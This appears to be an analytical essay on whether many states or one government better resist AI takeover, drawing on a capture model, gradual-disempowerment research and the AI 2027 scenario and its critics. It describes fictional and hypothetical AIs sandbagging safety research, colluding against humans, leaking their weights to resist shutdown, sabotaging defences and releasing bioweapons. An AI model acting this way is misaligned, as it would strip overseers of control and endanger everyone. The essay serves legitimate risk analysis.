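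If *a* is 5 percent and *r* is 20 percent, the captured share *x* settles at *a*/*r*, or a quarter. At that point AI systems capture 5 percent of the free three quarters each year, which is 3.75 percent of all institutions, and the free ones restore the same number. If *r* is only 4 percent, capture always outpaces restoration, and AI systems eventually control every institution.

Captured institutions might also help to capture others. For example, a captured personnel office could recommend officials who favour the AI to other ministries. If captured institutions spread capture at a rate *s*, again multiplied by the free share, the equation becomes

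d*x*/d*t* = (1 − *x*)[*a* − (*r* − *s*)*x*].

The long-run share is now *a*/(*r* − *s*), or 100 percent if *r* − *s* is *a* or less. If *a* is 5 percent and *r* is 20 percent, AI controls half the institutions in the long run when *s* is 10 percent, and all of them when *s* is 15 percent or more.

The table shows the share under AI control if every institution starts free and *a* is 5 percent.

| Restoration rate, *r* | Spread rate, *s* | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years | Long run |
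|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 21% | 24% | 25% | 25% |
| 20% | 10% | 28% | 39% | 48% | 50% |
| 20% | 15% | 33% | 50% | 71% | 100% |
| 4% | 0 | 34% | 53% | 76% | 100% |

These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured how quickly AI could capture institutions or how quickly others could restore them. But the table suggests that early counts would be a poor guide to the outcome. After ten years, the shares range only from 21 to 34 percent, so investigators who missed some captured institutions could easily confuse a stable situation with a hopeless one.

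The equation probably overstates the potential for late recovery. With *r* at 20 percent and no spread, it predicts that a world in which AI controls 90 percent of institutions would bring that share down to half in about 17 years. This is hard to believe if the captured 90 percent includes the armies. If free institutions could restore others only while they were in the majority, a world could not recover once AI controlled more than half of its institutions.

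### Why the number of institutions matters

The equation doesn't include the number of institutions, but that number matters once chance plays a part. Suppose that capture and restoration happen at random, at average rates of 5 and 20 percent a year, and that captured institutions do not spread capture. A single institution has no other institution to restore it, so it lasts 20 years on average. The average time until AI controls every institution at once is 50 years with two institutions, about 290 years with five, and about 4,650 years with ten.

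More institutions help much less if repair is weak. With *r* at 4 percent, ten institutions last about 89 years on average. A shared flaw would also remove most of the benefit. If it gave AI systems a 1 percent chance each year of capturing all the institutions at once, they would last at most 100 years on average, however many there were.

These results favour many independent institutions, which need not belong to different states. A world government with ten courts and agencies that could overrule one another might last longer than ten states that could not intervene in each other's affairs. But the world government's leaders might be able to abolish its courts, whereas no single leadership could abolish the courts of ten sovereign states.

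### When AI systems do the checking

People may not be able to provide these checks for long. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) argues that efforts to suppress influence-seeking AI systems work only while the people or systems doing the suppressing understand more than the AI they are trying to suppress. Once AI is more sophisticated than people, the checks must themselves use AI, which may also seek influence.

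In the capture model, this would lower *r* and might raise *s*. Lowering *r* has a larger effect as *r* approaches the capture rate. With no spread, lowering *r* from 20 to 10 percent raises the long-run share under AI control from a quarter to a half, and lowering it another five points raises that share to 100 percent. A government could therefore automate much of its auditing with modest effects and then lose control after automating a little more.

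Successful checks may also leave people unprepared. Christiano points out that if people reliably stop small failures, they may never see the medium-sized failure that would persuade them to act before an irreversible catastrophe. He imagines military leaders finding that their automated forces ignore an order. Their response could then fail for the same reason. Having many states is a clear advantage if another country's army still obeys its commanders, but that requires that its systems have not failed at the same time.

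### Gradual disempowerment in the economy, culture and the state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI tried to take it. People influence institutions deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also serve people because they depend on human work and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy or a state without it.

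Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US economic output, and wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 percent for over a century. People therefore both produce most goods and decide what the economy should produce. If AI replaces their labour, they lose their main source of income and much of their influence as consumers.

Companies would have strong reasons to replace human workers with AI. Training a human expert takes years, while a company can copy an AI as soon as it has the computers to run it. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and obey safety and minimum-wage laws for human workers, but they face few equivalent costs for AI. People might then stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, which would give companies even more reason to replace them.

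As a result, people could remain rich but control a shrinking part of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the more extreme case, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford basic needs.

The argument about culture is that AI could remove a limit on harmful ideologies. Such ideologies have spread throughout history, but one that destroyed the communities that believed in it usually disappeared with them. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, an ideology could flourish even if no people survived. AI could also find ways to exploit human weaknesses faster than societies learned to resist them.

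States have depended on people for taxes, soldiers and officials, which gave many rulers a reason to educate their citizens and grant them political rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-funded state to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore its citizens. Police officers and soldiers can also limit rulers by refusing orders, but this check would disappear if AI did their jobs. Elections might continue while AI systems drafted the laws, interpreted them and advised politicians on which to pass.

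Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state, the economy and culture can corrupt one another as well as check one another, as when tobacco companies used their money to influence both governments and public attitudes. Attempts to fix the problem in one of them may also move it to another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would keep their purchasing power but depend on a government that no longer depended on them.

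### How competition between states can make fragmentation harmful

In a world with many states, competition between them adds another reason to replace people with AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that countries that rely on humans for defence, economic development or regulation may lose power to countries that rely more on AI. They warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least control.

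Suppose two countries begin with equal economies. One keeps people in charge and grows 3 percent a year, while the other automates its government and industry and grows 10 percent a year. The first country's share of their combined output falls to 34 percent after 10 years, 21 percent after 20, and 12 percent after 30. No AI has captured the first country, and its courts and elections may work perfectly, but it has less and less influence over the future. It may also have to choose between automating its army and being unable to defend itself.

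The capture model gives every institution equal weight, so a world in which three quarters of states are free of capture looks fairly safe, even if those states have only 5 percent of the world's output and computing power.

Competition also reverses the effect of comparing institutions. When an AI has secretly captured a ministry, comparison with ministries abroad may reveal the bias. But when an AI is faster and cheaper than human officials, the same comparison gives other governments a reason to replace their own officials with it.

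Christiano similarly predicts that states which slow down will rapidly fall behind economically and militarily. He adds that apparent prosperity is one of the easily measured goals that AI systems will pursue. Police forces might use AI to hide failures and make people feel safer without reducing crime, and companies might increase profits through manipulation. The countries that automated most would then look more successful than they were, and governments that had slowed down would find it harder to defend that choice.

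Some of this pressure would exist even without fragmentation, because companies within a single country compete too, and a world government might automate its own administration to save money. But a world government could require all companies to keep people in certain jobs without worrying that a foreign rival would take advantage, while separate states would need an agreement to do the same.

### Critch's account of failure without a culprit

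Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes scenarios in which AI leads to human extinction without any single human or AI causing it. A notice for Oregon State University's *AI alignment reading group* quotes his definition of a robust agent-agnostic process as one that is "not particularly sensitive to which agents carry out which parts". He gives wars and economies as obvious examples. If one supplier in a competitive market refuses to cut costs, another can take its place, and the market continues much as before.

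Critch and Stuart Russell describe a related danger called a "production web", which Kulveit and colleagues quote. Companies automate to work faster, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those deals are faster too. Eventually the companies can supply one another with everything they need. They have no commercial reason to protect people because they no longer depend on human workers or customers, and humans fail to agree on when to slow the process down.

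Even if each company's AI faithfully served its shareholders, companies might still harm their owners by each adding to a shared problem such as pollution. A company that stopped polluting would bear the full cost but gain only a small part of the benefit, so even a loyal AI might advise against stopping. A regulator that covered all the companies could solve this problem, but in a divided world production could move to wherever the rules were weakest.

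Critch considers this kind of outcome likely. In a 2024 statement that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he gave an additional 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction, with most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. This estimate is a personal judgement, and it depends on competition staying strong even as people see the danger.

### Whether people would really lose control

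*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes, argues that ordinary people might lose power but some would probably keep it. Workers may stop earning wages, but some people will still own companies, land and computers, and AI could invest their income. Governments could tax any wages that AIs earned. As long as people had most of the money, their spending would also determine which films, books and ideas were profitable. On this view, the likely result is that a few people become extremely powerful, which is a serious danger but not an AI takeover.

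Owning capital may not protect people for long, however. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge, who points out that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite being much richer at the start. People who own most of the world's wealth when AI takes their jobs might likewise lose influence if new wealth grows quickly under AI control. But entrepreneurs were allowed to own what they built, and governments could refuse to give AIs that right.

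The notes also argue that for everyone to be disempowered, the leaders of the main countries and AI companies, perhaps only a few dozen people, would have to keep competing until they lost control themselves. Honest AIs would warn these leaders of the danger and could help them reach an agreement. The notes estimate that everyone being disempowered despite the technical problem of AI alignment being solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

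Leaders might keep such an agreement because they would deal with one another repeatedly. Under the payoffs that advocates of racing assume, two countries get 3 each in every round when both show restraint. A country that breaks the agreement gets 4 once and, if its rival responds in kind, 2 in every later round. A country then does better by showing restraint as long as the chance of another round is above 50 percent. But if breaking the agreement gave it a lasting lead worth 3.5 in every later round, it would never do better by showing restraint. The case for cooperation therefore depends on states being able to detect cheating and catch up before the lead becomes permanent.

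The most persuasive version of gradual disempowerment in the notes involves about 20 leading AI companies, hundreds of smaller ones that adapt their products, and several geopolitical blocs that each develop AI. So many competitors find it much harder to agree, and people gain an advantage by using AI that is useful but slightly misaligned. Fragmentation and AI multipolarity therefore help make the danger plausible even to a sceptic.

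Gradual change may also give people time to respond. According to the notes, societies will probably understand the problem better as it develops and have AI that can help solve it. Millions of AI systems working on alignment, each thinking over a hundred times faster than a person, might remove the mild misalignment on which the scenario depends. This is less reassuring if those systems quietly obstruct the work, but independent checks may help against that kind of capture.

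### Resistance and differences between countries

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios treat society as too passive because they include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as protests, strikes and new laws. English textile workers destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, and agricultural workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks today's threatened workers may be better able to organise because many are highly skilled professionals.

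Jedlička also expects countries to adopt AI in different ways. The European Union has traditionally regulated markets and protected workers, while China's Communist Party can control companies and public debate. The United States has generally preferred voluntary rules. He therefore thinks several different outcomes are more likely than a uniform, global loss of human influence.

Resistance in one country could give others an example to follow, and differences between countries could keep them from all making the same mistake. But Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. Governments may find automated police and surveillance useful against future protesters, and Jedlička accepts that governments could become stronger by suppressing a revolt. Different policies also don't protect cautious countries from losing power to less cautious ones, and Jedlička accepts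 that some paths may still end in disempowerment.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) also discusses the choice between central control and many independent checks. Her "decisive" risk is an abrupt event, such as an attack by a superintelligence, that causes extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. "Accumulative" risk comes from many smaller harms that weaken society until another shock causes an irreversible collapse. Accumulative risk differs from capture because it doesn't require an AI that seeks power, and from gradual disempowerment because it ends in a breakdown rather than an economy that runs smoothly without people.

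Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda, surveillance and unemployment have damaged trust in institutions, and the world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one. A cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments are too preoccupied and distrustful to coordinate, so regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The blocs' economic warfare makes the world less stable and their rivalry makes recovery harder, although having separate blocs might have stopped a technical failure from spreading.

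Such a collapse might not be permanent, since past civilisations have fallen without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic does show how quickly a crisis can spread, but the recovery from it is a reason to doubt that a larger shock would be irreversible.

For decisive risk, Kasirzadeh recommends central controls similar to those on nuclear weapons, including international monitoring and coordinated emergency responses. For accumulative risk, she recommends many oversight bodies that watch different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do. She would combine the two, with central oversight of the most advanced AI and distributed monitoring of its effects.

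Distributed monitoring does not require many sovereign states. A world government could have separate regulators for finance, health and energy, and they might share data more readily than regulators in rival blocs.

### When many checks help

The time available matters only in relation to how fast institutions can act. With *r* at 20 percent, an institution that AI has captured takes at least five years on average to recover. If free institutions could restore it in about one year (*r* at 100 percent), the long-run share under AI control would fall from 25 to 5 percent. But if AI systems captured 20 percent of free institutions each year instead of 5 percent, the five-year recovery process would fail completely. A takeover that lasts decades can therefore be too fast for courts that take years to reach a decision.

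Using different suppliers may not be enough to make checks independent. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile and sometimes hostile persona called Sydney. Posts and news stories about it entered the training data of later models, and Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small, but a more dangerous trait could spread the same way to AI systems that governments had chosen for their independence. Having people do some of the checks would reduce this risk, provided they could still understand what they were checking.

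Institutions must also have enough power to correct one another. A majority stays free in the long run only if *r* − *s* is more than twice *a*, and exposing a captured ministry does little to raise *r* if nobody can remove the AI. States could agree in advance to let foreign inspectors examine important AI systems, or to suspend a government's access to shared networks and data if it refused inspection. But a captured government could accuse free ones and use the same procedures to spread its control.

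None of this protects people from being outcompeted. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AIs may own, and taxing AI revenue to support human participation. They expect such limits to be temporary, because the incentive to evade them grows with the wealth a country gives up by complying. The limits also have to apply widely, so states would need to coordinate on how much to automate while remaining independent enough to detect and resist capture. An agreement could require each state to keep human judges, auditors and military commanders without requiring all states to follow the same policies or use the same AI.

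## A mixed case: the AI 2027 scenario and the dispute over it

A takeover is harder to judge when it passes through several modes. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025), a detailed fictional forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues ran about 25 tabletop exercises to prepare it and wrote two endings. People stay in control in the "slowdown" ending, but AI kills almost everyone in 2030 in the "race" ending, which the team found more plausible.

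The race ending starts with rivalry between the United States and China. Officials then come to trust AI advisers, the two countries' AIs make a secret agreement, and their joint successor attacks. Political fragmentation has a different effect at each stage.

### The race ending, stage by stage

In AI 2027, the American company OpenBrain competes with DeepCent, which controls most of China's AI computing power. China steals an OpenBrain model in early 2027 and is two months behind by September. OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. For example, Agent-4 does better on some safety research when they add random noise to it, which suggests it had been deliberately doing the work badly. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, but a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to continue, largely because a pause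 might give China the lead.

Fragmentation hurts at this stage. Agent-4 has made OpenBrain's research about 50 times faster, so a two-month lead equals about eight years of ordinary progress, and the committee will not risk losing that lead. In November, China's leader offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause development, partly because the evidence of misalignment scares him. The United States refuses because it is winning. A world government would have had no foreign rival to fear, though it might still have ignored its safety team.

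Other states also act as critics. When a whistleblower leaks the evidence about Agent-4, European leaders, India, Israel, Russia and China demand a pause. But they cannot enforce one, and Americans can easily dismiss China's warning as an attempt to catch up.

In AI 2027, Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of OpenBrain's. Within months, most senior American officials rely on Agent-5 for advice. It gains influence through ordinary lobbying, by trading favours and giving better advice than any human could. The scenario describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their future.

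This is gradual capture, and fragmentation makes it easier because each government fears the other more than it fears its own AI. Agent-5 does not advise the Chinese government, so fragmentation could have helped if China had had a trustworthy AI. But China relies on DeepCent-2, which is also misaligned. DeepCent-2 understands what Agent-5 is doing and keeps quiet about it. Each AI then warns its own country's generals about the other country's new weapons, and both armies hand over more control.

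The American and Chinese AIs have different goals but agree to support each other against humans. In 2029 they propose a peace treaty under which both countries will replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It serves the two old AIs, though people believe it will care about both nations. Replacing the old AIs in stages makes cheating dangerous. If the United States broke the treaty when the replacement was 30 percent complete, it would have to fight that 30 percent of its own infrastructure as well as all of China's.

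Two hundred governments still exist, but their number now hardly matters because the AI that runs the American and Chinese economies has no rival. To outsiders, the treaty looks like the international cooperation that critics of fragmentation have been asking for.

Consensus-1 waits until robot factories have spread around the world. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons, which silently infect people until a chemical spray triggers them. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors. Fragmentation makes no difference at this stage, because Consensus-1 has already captured the institutions that might have resisted. The attack is quick, but it depends on more than two years of preparation.

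### How the authors have graded the scenario

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), written by two of the scenario's authors, estimates that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. At that rate, AI would advance from fully automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, instead of within 2027. The paper's adjusted estimate, which allows for slower growth in computing power and research staff, is between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

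They also found that the race was closer than they had expected. The scenario put OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind, but the real gap between the top American companies was more like zero to two months. A smaller gap helps a rival defend itself, because the leader wins only if its attack takes less time than the rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to prepare a defence. If the rival needs two months to prepare, reducing its lag from six months to one leaves the leader three months to complete an attack instead of eight.

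In episode 50 of the AXRP podcast (2026), Eli Lifland says he and his co-authors could probably have foreseen the close race between AI companies if they had guessed that no single company would have most of the computing power. He thinks such a race might make companies even less willing to slow down, but would also leave more centres of power that could check each other. These checks might fail if the government favoured one company and helped it crush the others. His point concerns AI multipolarity, not necessarily political fragmentation, since all the competing companies could be American.

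### Buterin's objection

Most critics of the scenario thought its dates were too early. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario lets the leading AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's defences stay about the same. The scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and Buterin argues that a world with such medicine should be much harder to wipe out with a virus.

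Buterin estimates that better air filtering could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by three, and stronger immune systems by 1.5. Together these would cut it 18-fold. A person with measles infects about 15 others on average in an unprotected population, so that number would fall to about 0.8 and outbreaks would die out. If each person with an engineered disease would otherwise infect 40 others, they could still infect about two. But sensors that detect unfamiliar viruses could reveal the disease before it silently infected everyone.

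These defences could deter an attack even if they only made its outcome uncertain, because Consensus-1 already controls most of the economy and has a lot to lose from a failed attack. But they might not be enough if the AI could wait and find a way around them.

Buterin says that defences on this scale require three conditions:

- Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and Consensus-1 does not control them all.
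- Consensus-1 cannot hack every country's or city's defences and disable them at once.
- Consensus-1 does not dominate information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

Having many states does not guarantee any of these. Governments could all buy their security systems from one company, which would defeat the purpose of having separate police forces and armies. Buterin would prefer them to combine local technology with open-source software. He also expects cybersecurity to favour defenders eventually, because developers could use AI to find flaws in their code before releasing it. He recommends a less centralised internet to help people resist persuasion, along with AI assistants that run on people's own devices and act in their users' interests. If time were short, protecting the politicians, officials and programmers who make the main decisions might be enough.

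All three conditions must hold at once. They are probably linked, because an AI that could hack every country's defences might also be able to control what people read.

Buterin concludes that dominance by one AI is dangerous even if its developers mean well, because nobody could stop it if it turned out to be misaligned. He therefore wants AI technology to spread widely enough to maintain a balance of power. He still favours slowing AI development, possibly through a treaty on the most advanced hardware.

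### Whether a six-month lead is too large

Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, reposted Buterin's essay as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) and answered it in the comments. He agrees that a friendly superintelligence could prepare in time against any particular attack, such as a biological weapon. But he expects the leading companies to have absorbed or crushed their competitors by then. He also thinks a six-month lead is probably too large for a friendly rival to overcome, because the leading AI could invent an attack the rival had not considered or sabotage its defences.

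Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, replies that a six-month lag seems manageable because robots and other physical infrastructure would take years to deploy. If an attack required three years of construction, a rival six months behind would have two and a half years to complete its defence.

The scenario's dates partly support Davidson. OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 in November 2027, and the biological attack comes more than two and a half years later. But people have probably lost their last chance to stay in control by the end of December 2027, about two months after the deployment. A rival six months behind might therefore be in time to install air filters if the decisive step is physical, like the biological attack, but too late if it is political, like Agent-5 winning the government's trust.

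A close rival to the leading AI helps only if the rival is aligned. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader throughout the period of rapid self-improvement. But he expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months, so a careful company would fall too far behind and all the best AIs might be misaligned. Davidson draws a more hopeful conclusion from Buterin's argument, which is that one company solving alignment may be enough if a somewhat slower AI can still defend people. He sees this as a reason not to merge the companies into a single project.

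### Local defences against a stronger army

Kokotajlo thinks Buterin's conditions might prevent a sudden, total AI victory but would not keep humans from losing a longer war. Even if France protected its power grid and networks from hacking, it would still have to fight the robots and drones of the American and Chinese economies. Kokotajlo accepts that a real takeover might be a messy war instead of the clean attack in the scenario, but he still expects humans to lose.

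Lukas Finnveden, another AI researcher, suggests that even one country could have several independent forces if different companies supplied the AI for different military units. Kokotajlo agrees that the United States could do this but predicts that it would not, because it would slow the country down in the race against China and because officials would already trust OpenBrain's AIs. If he is right, rivalry with China would remove this safeguard within the United States.

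Another difficulty is that people would need AI to develop many of the defences. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, points out that if the best AIs were all working together, they could fail to produce any defence that threatened their plans, or produce a poor version of it. Having hundreds of AI companies might not solve this, since they would train their systems with similar methods and data.

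Davidson thinks such sabotage might expose the AI. OpenBrain could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defences and compare its list with one from human experts. If the AI had left out an obviously good idea, the company would have a reason to investigate. Kokotajlo doubts that employees would agree on what the omission meant, but he accepts that this would change if the whole company distrusted the AI. An independent state with its own experts could make the same comparison, provided its leaders were still suspicious.

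### Would rival AIs cooperate or fight?

Finnveden argues that if several superintelligent AIs were misaligned and none was on humanity's side, they could probably overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. The blogger titotal instead expects slow takeovers to turn into fights among AIs. If an AI waited years before attacking, developers would keep building new AIs with different goals, and each would become a possible threat to the others.

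The number of AIs affects which outcome is more likely. If each member of a conspiracy had an independent 10 percent chance of betraying it, a conspiracy of two would have an 81 percent chance of holding together, while a conspiracy of ten would have only about a 35 percent chance. However, AIs with similar training might make the same choice, which would reduce the advantage of having many. A fight between the AIs also might not help people much, because if the rivals ran different countries' armies, it would be a war between those countries.

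Humans could also try to split the conspiracy with a better offer. One commenter, GideonF, imagines three misaligned AIs that would each get a third of the universe's resources by defeating humanity. Humanity could offer one of them 80 percent to change sides. If the AIs' plan had a 90 percent chance of success, each could expect 30 percent. An AI would therefore gain by switching if it thought humans had more than a 37.5 percent chance of both winning and keeping their promise.

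Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, answers that humans could not hold a superintelligence to such a deal. It could betray them after helping them defeat its rivals, and any tools it gave them for checking its honesty might be faulty. Davidson replies that the AIs would have trouble trusting one another too, because they would be planning to lie and break the law. Humans have courts and other institutions that make promises more believable. An AI that gained little from extra resources might also accept much less than 80 percent.

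Finnveden supports trying to make deals with AIs but doubts that they would reliably prevent a takeover. Even if a large enough offer would work, he thinks people would probably not make it. If the AIs accused one another, humans might also be unable to tell which was telling the truth. The AIs could arrange for each of them to keep some power after the takeover instead of relying on promises. Davidson eventually accepts that superintelligent AIs would probably become good enough at making deals, while humans might not.

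Fragmentation gives an AI that wants to change sides more governments to approach. If one ignored its warning, another might listen and have the authority to offer it something in return. But fragmentation can also hurt, since an AI could offer to help one government against another.

### An AI that offers states an advantage

Steven Veld's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) explores this possibility. It changes two of *AI 2027*'s assumptions by giving OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind and having Agent-4 resist being shut down. In comments on Veld's scenario, Kokotajlo admits that Agent-4's failure to resist is a flaw in the original slowdown ending.

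Agent-4, which manages much of OpenBrain's security, lets Chinese hackers steal its weights so that it can ally with China's misaligned AI. An American competitor's trustworthy AI, Elara-3, then helps the US government find evidence against Agent-4, and the president orders it shut down. DeepCent decides to freeze its stolen copies too, but before it finishes, Agent-4 secretly sends its weights to computers around the world. It then publishes the weights and tells the leaders of several dozen countries that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. It promises them technology that would let them compete with the United States.

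The American government threatens trade restrictions against any country that runs Agent-4. It also offers cooperative countries a share of 15 percent of its AI computing power if they let American inspectors check their large data centres. Most close American allies could accept these terms comfortably, and in the scenario they all do. More than a dozen other countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and begin using Agent-4.

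These countries choose to be havens because their leaders, though they don't fully trust Agent-4, worry more about American power. Suppose a leader values dependence on the United States at 2, equality with it at 6 and an AI takeover at 0. Accepting Agent-4's offer is then worthwhile if the leader thinks the chance of a takeover is below two thirds. Agent-4 doesn't need to persuade many leaders. If it approached 40 countries and each had an independent 5 percent chance of accepting, there would be about an 87 percent chance that at least one would accept.

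Political fragmentation hurts in Veld's scenario, but having power spread among several AIs helps. Elara-3 exists because several companies were competing, and it later helps the United States regain its lead. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally gain control of many weapons but estimate only a 10 percent chance of taking over, so they settle for three quarters of outer space. Elara-3 and the people it serves keep Earth and the remaining quarter.

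This relatively good outcome depends on optimistic assumptions. Veld is more hopeful about alignment than his colleagues, and he chose a peaceful ending partly because a world war would have been harder to model. In his story, researchers can also recognise Agent-4 on other countries' computers by its "fingerprint", but he says this might be impossible in practice. If so, inspectors would need to examine everything the data centres were running, and more countries might refuse.

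### How the verdict can reverse

Someone who wanted a world government in September 2027 of the original scenario might regret having one by 2029. Suppose a pause would prevent a takeover, and separate states have a 20 percent chance of agreeing to pause, while a world government has a 60 percent chance of pausing. Suppose also that without a pause, separate states have a 40 percent chance of resisting a takeover, but a world government has only a 10 percent chance because the AI needs to capture just one leadership.

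Before anyone decides whether to pause, the world government is safer. Its chance of avoiding a takeover is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 64 percent, compared with 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 52 percent, for separate states. But if the chance to pause has passed, separate states are four times as likely to resist a takeover. They would also be safer from the start if better local defences raised their chance of resisting without a pause above 55 percent.

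States would do best to decide jointly to pause and keep separate defences in case that failed. If a treaty gave them the world government's 60 percent chance of pausing, and they kept their 40 percent chance of resisting, their total chance would be 76 percent. Kokotajlo and his colleagues now recommend something similar in a new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes how, in this scenario, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway self-improvement. This delays superintelligence until 2040 and gives people time to solve alignment and spread the technology's power widely. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, stress that the plan is a proposal and not a prediction.

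Such a treaty would have to avoid the trap in the race ending, where the AIs design both the agreement and the system that enforces it. The two countries would need compliance checks that people understood, and each would need to keep some defences that the shared system could not switch off.

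## The assumptions on which optimists and pessimists differ

Fragmentation can hurt at one stage of a takeover and help at the next, so an overall verdict depends on several assumptions. The table lists six that decide most verdicts.

| Assumption | Answer that favours fragmentation | Answer that favours unity or close coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover speed | The attack is slow enough for free states to notice it and respond | The attack is so fast that only preventing it would help |
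| Takeover mode | AI gradually captures institutions | Rogue copies spread from the least watchful state |
| Lag between rivals | A second AI is close enough behind to defend itself in time | The leader can defeat every rival, so having rivals only adds pressure to race |
| Independence of defences | States use different AI systems, suppliers and staff | One flaw would defeat all the states, but a unified authority could avoid it |
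| Alignment of the strongest AIs | At least one is on humanity's side and can protect people | All are hostile, or all obey owners who might attack one another |
| Capture of a unified authority | An AI or a small group could take over its leadership | Its courts, armies and agencies could stop one another from being captured |

These answers affect one another. If an attack takes an afternoon, it hardly matters whether a world government's courts could have resisted capture over twenty years. If AI captures institutions over decades, a rival AI four months behind has time to catch up, and whether its defences are independent matters much more than the lag.

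Alignment and independence are also linked. If each of ten AIs had an independent 10 percent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one was aligned would be about 65 percent. If all ten were trained with the same methods and were either all aligned or all misaligned, that chance would be only 10 percent.

People, as well as a hostile AI, could capture a unified authority. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* warns that a state that won an AI race might not remain stable, because an engineer or a hacker could insert a backdoor into its AI and use it to seize power. A unified authority that depended on one AI system would expose the whole world to this risk.

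### Positions that favour dispersal

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer several AIs to one because some of them would probably be aligned, even if only 10 percent of all AIs were. They have in mind a takeover in which one AI attacks its rivals. Several AIs can survive only if the attack is slow enough for a second AI to prepare its defence, which may be unlikely. For someone who expects the second AI to be months behind the leader, but attack and defence to take days, their illustrative probabilities add up to at least a 92 percent chance of a single winner. People who want several AIs to survive may therefore have to shorten the leader's lead deliberately.

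Other people who favour dispersal base their argument on power instead of alignment. They argue that even a hostile AI can do little harm if it controls little, so no person, company or machine should control much. Similarly, an organism can survive the death of any one cell. Human empires have also often broken up after their founders died.

This argument assumes that an AI would gain power slowly, and in one place where others could see it. But a billion copies of an AI, each with a little influence, might together have as much power as a single dominant system, and they would not die of old age. People would also need some way to stop hostile systems from growing. A police AI strong enough to do this everywhere would be a dangerous concentration of power, while a group of weaker police AIs would have to be able to cooperate.

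The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because better AI has little effect until companies build products with it and people reorganise their work. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, partly because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around it. Narayanan and Kapoor think similar delays would slow AI's economic impact even if AI research became extremely fast.

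Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that restrict powerful AI to a few organisations, partly because many applications would then share one model's flaws. Many computers shared the flaws in Microsoft Windows that worms exploited in the 2000s in the same way. They prefer competing developers, openly available models and several regulators. Their arguments mainly support dispersing control of AI, which could happen within one state.

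Their recommendation depends on their view of takeoff. They acknowledge that competition and open models might make a superintelligence harder to control, and that defending against one would require concentrating power. They therefore want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

Narayanan and Kapoor also see little reason for countries to race to the bottom on safety, because a country that uses unsafe AI suffers most of the accidents itself. They compare AI to nuclear power, which, unlike nuclear weapons, did not cause an arms race. But a takeover would harm every country, including those that had been careful. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay also explicitly excludes military AI, which would probably matter most in a seizure by force.

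Narayanan and Kapoor consider a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI speculative. An organisation would normally test an AI on minor decisions before trusting it with important ones, and would replace it if it behaved badly. An AI that was waiting for more power could pass these tests by behaving well. They regard such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine the inside of a system and use other AIs to help detect deception.

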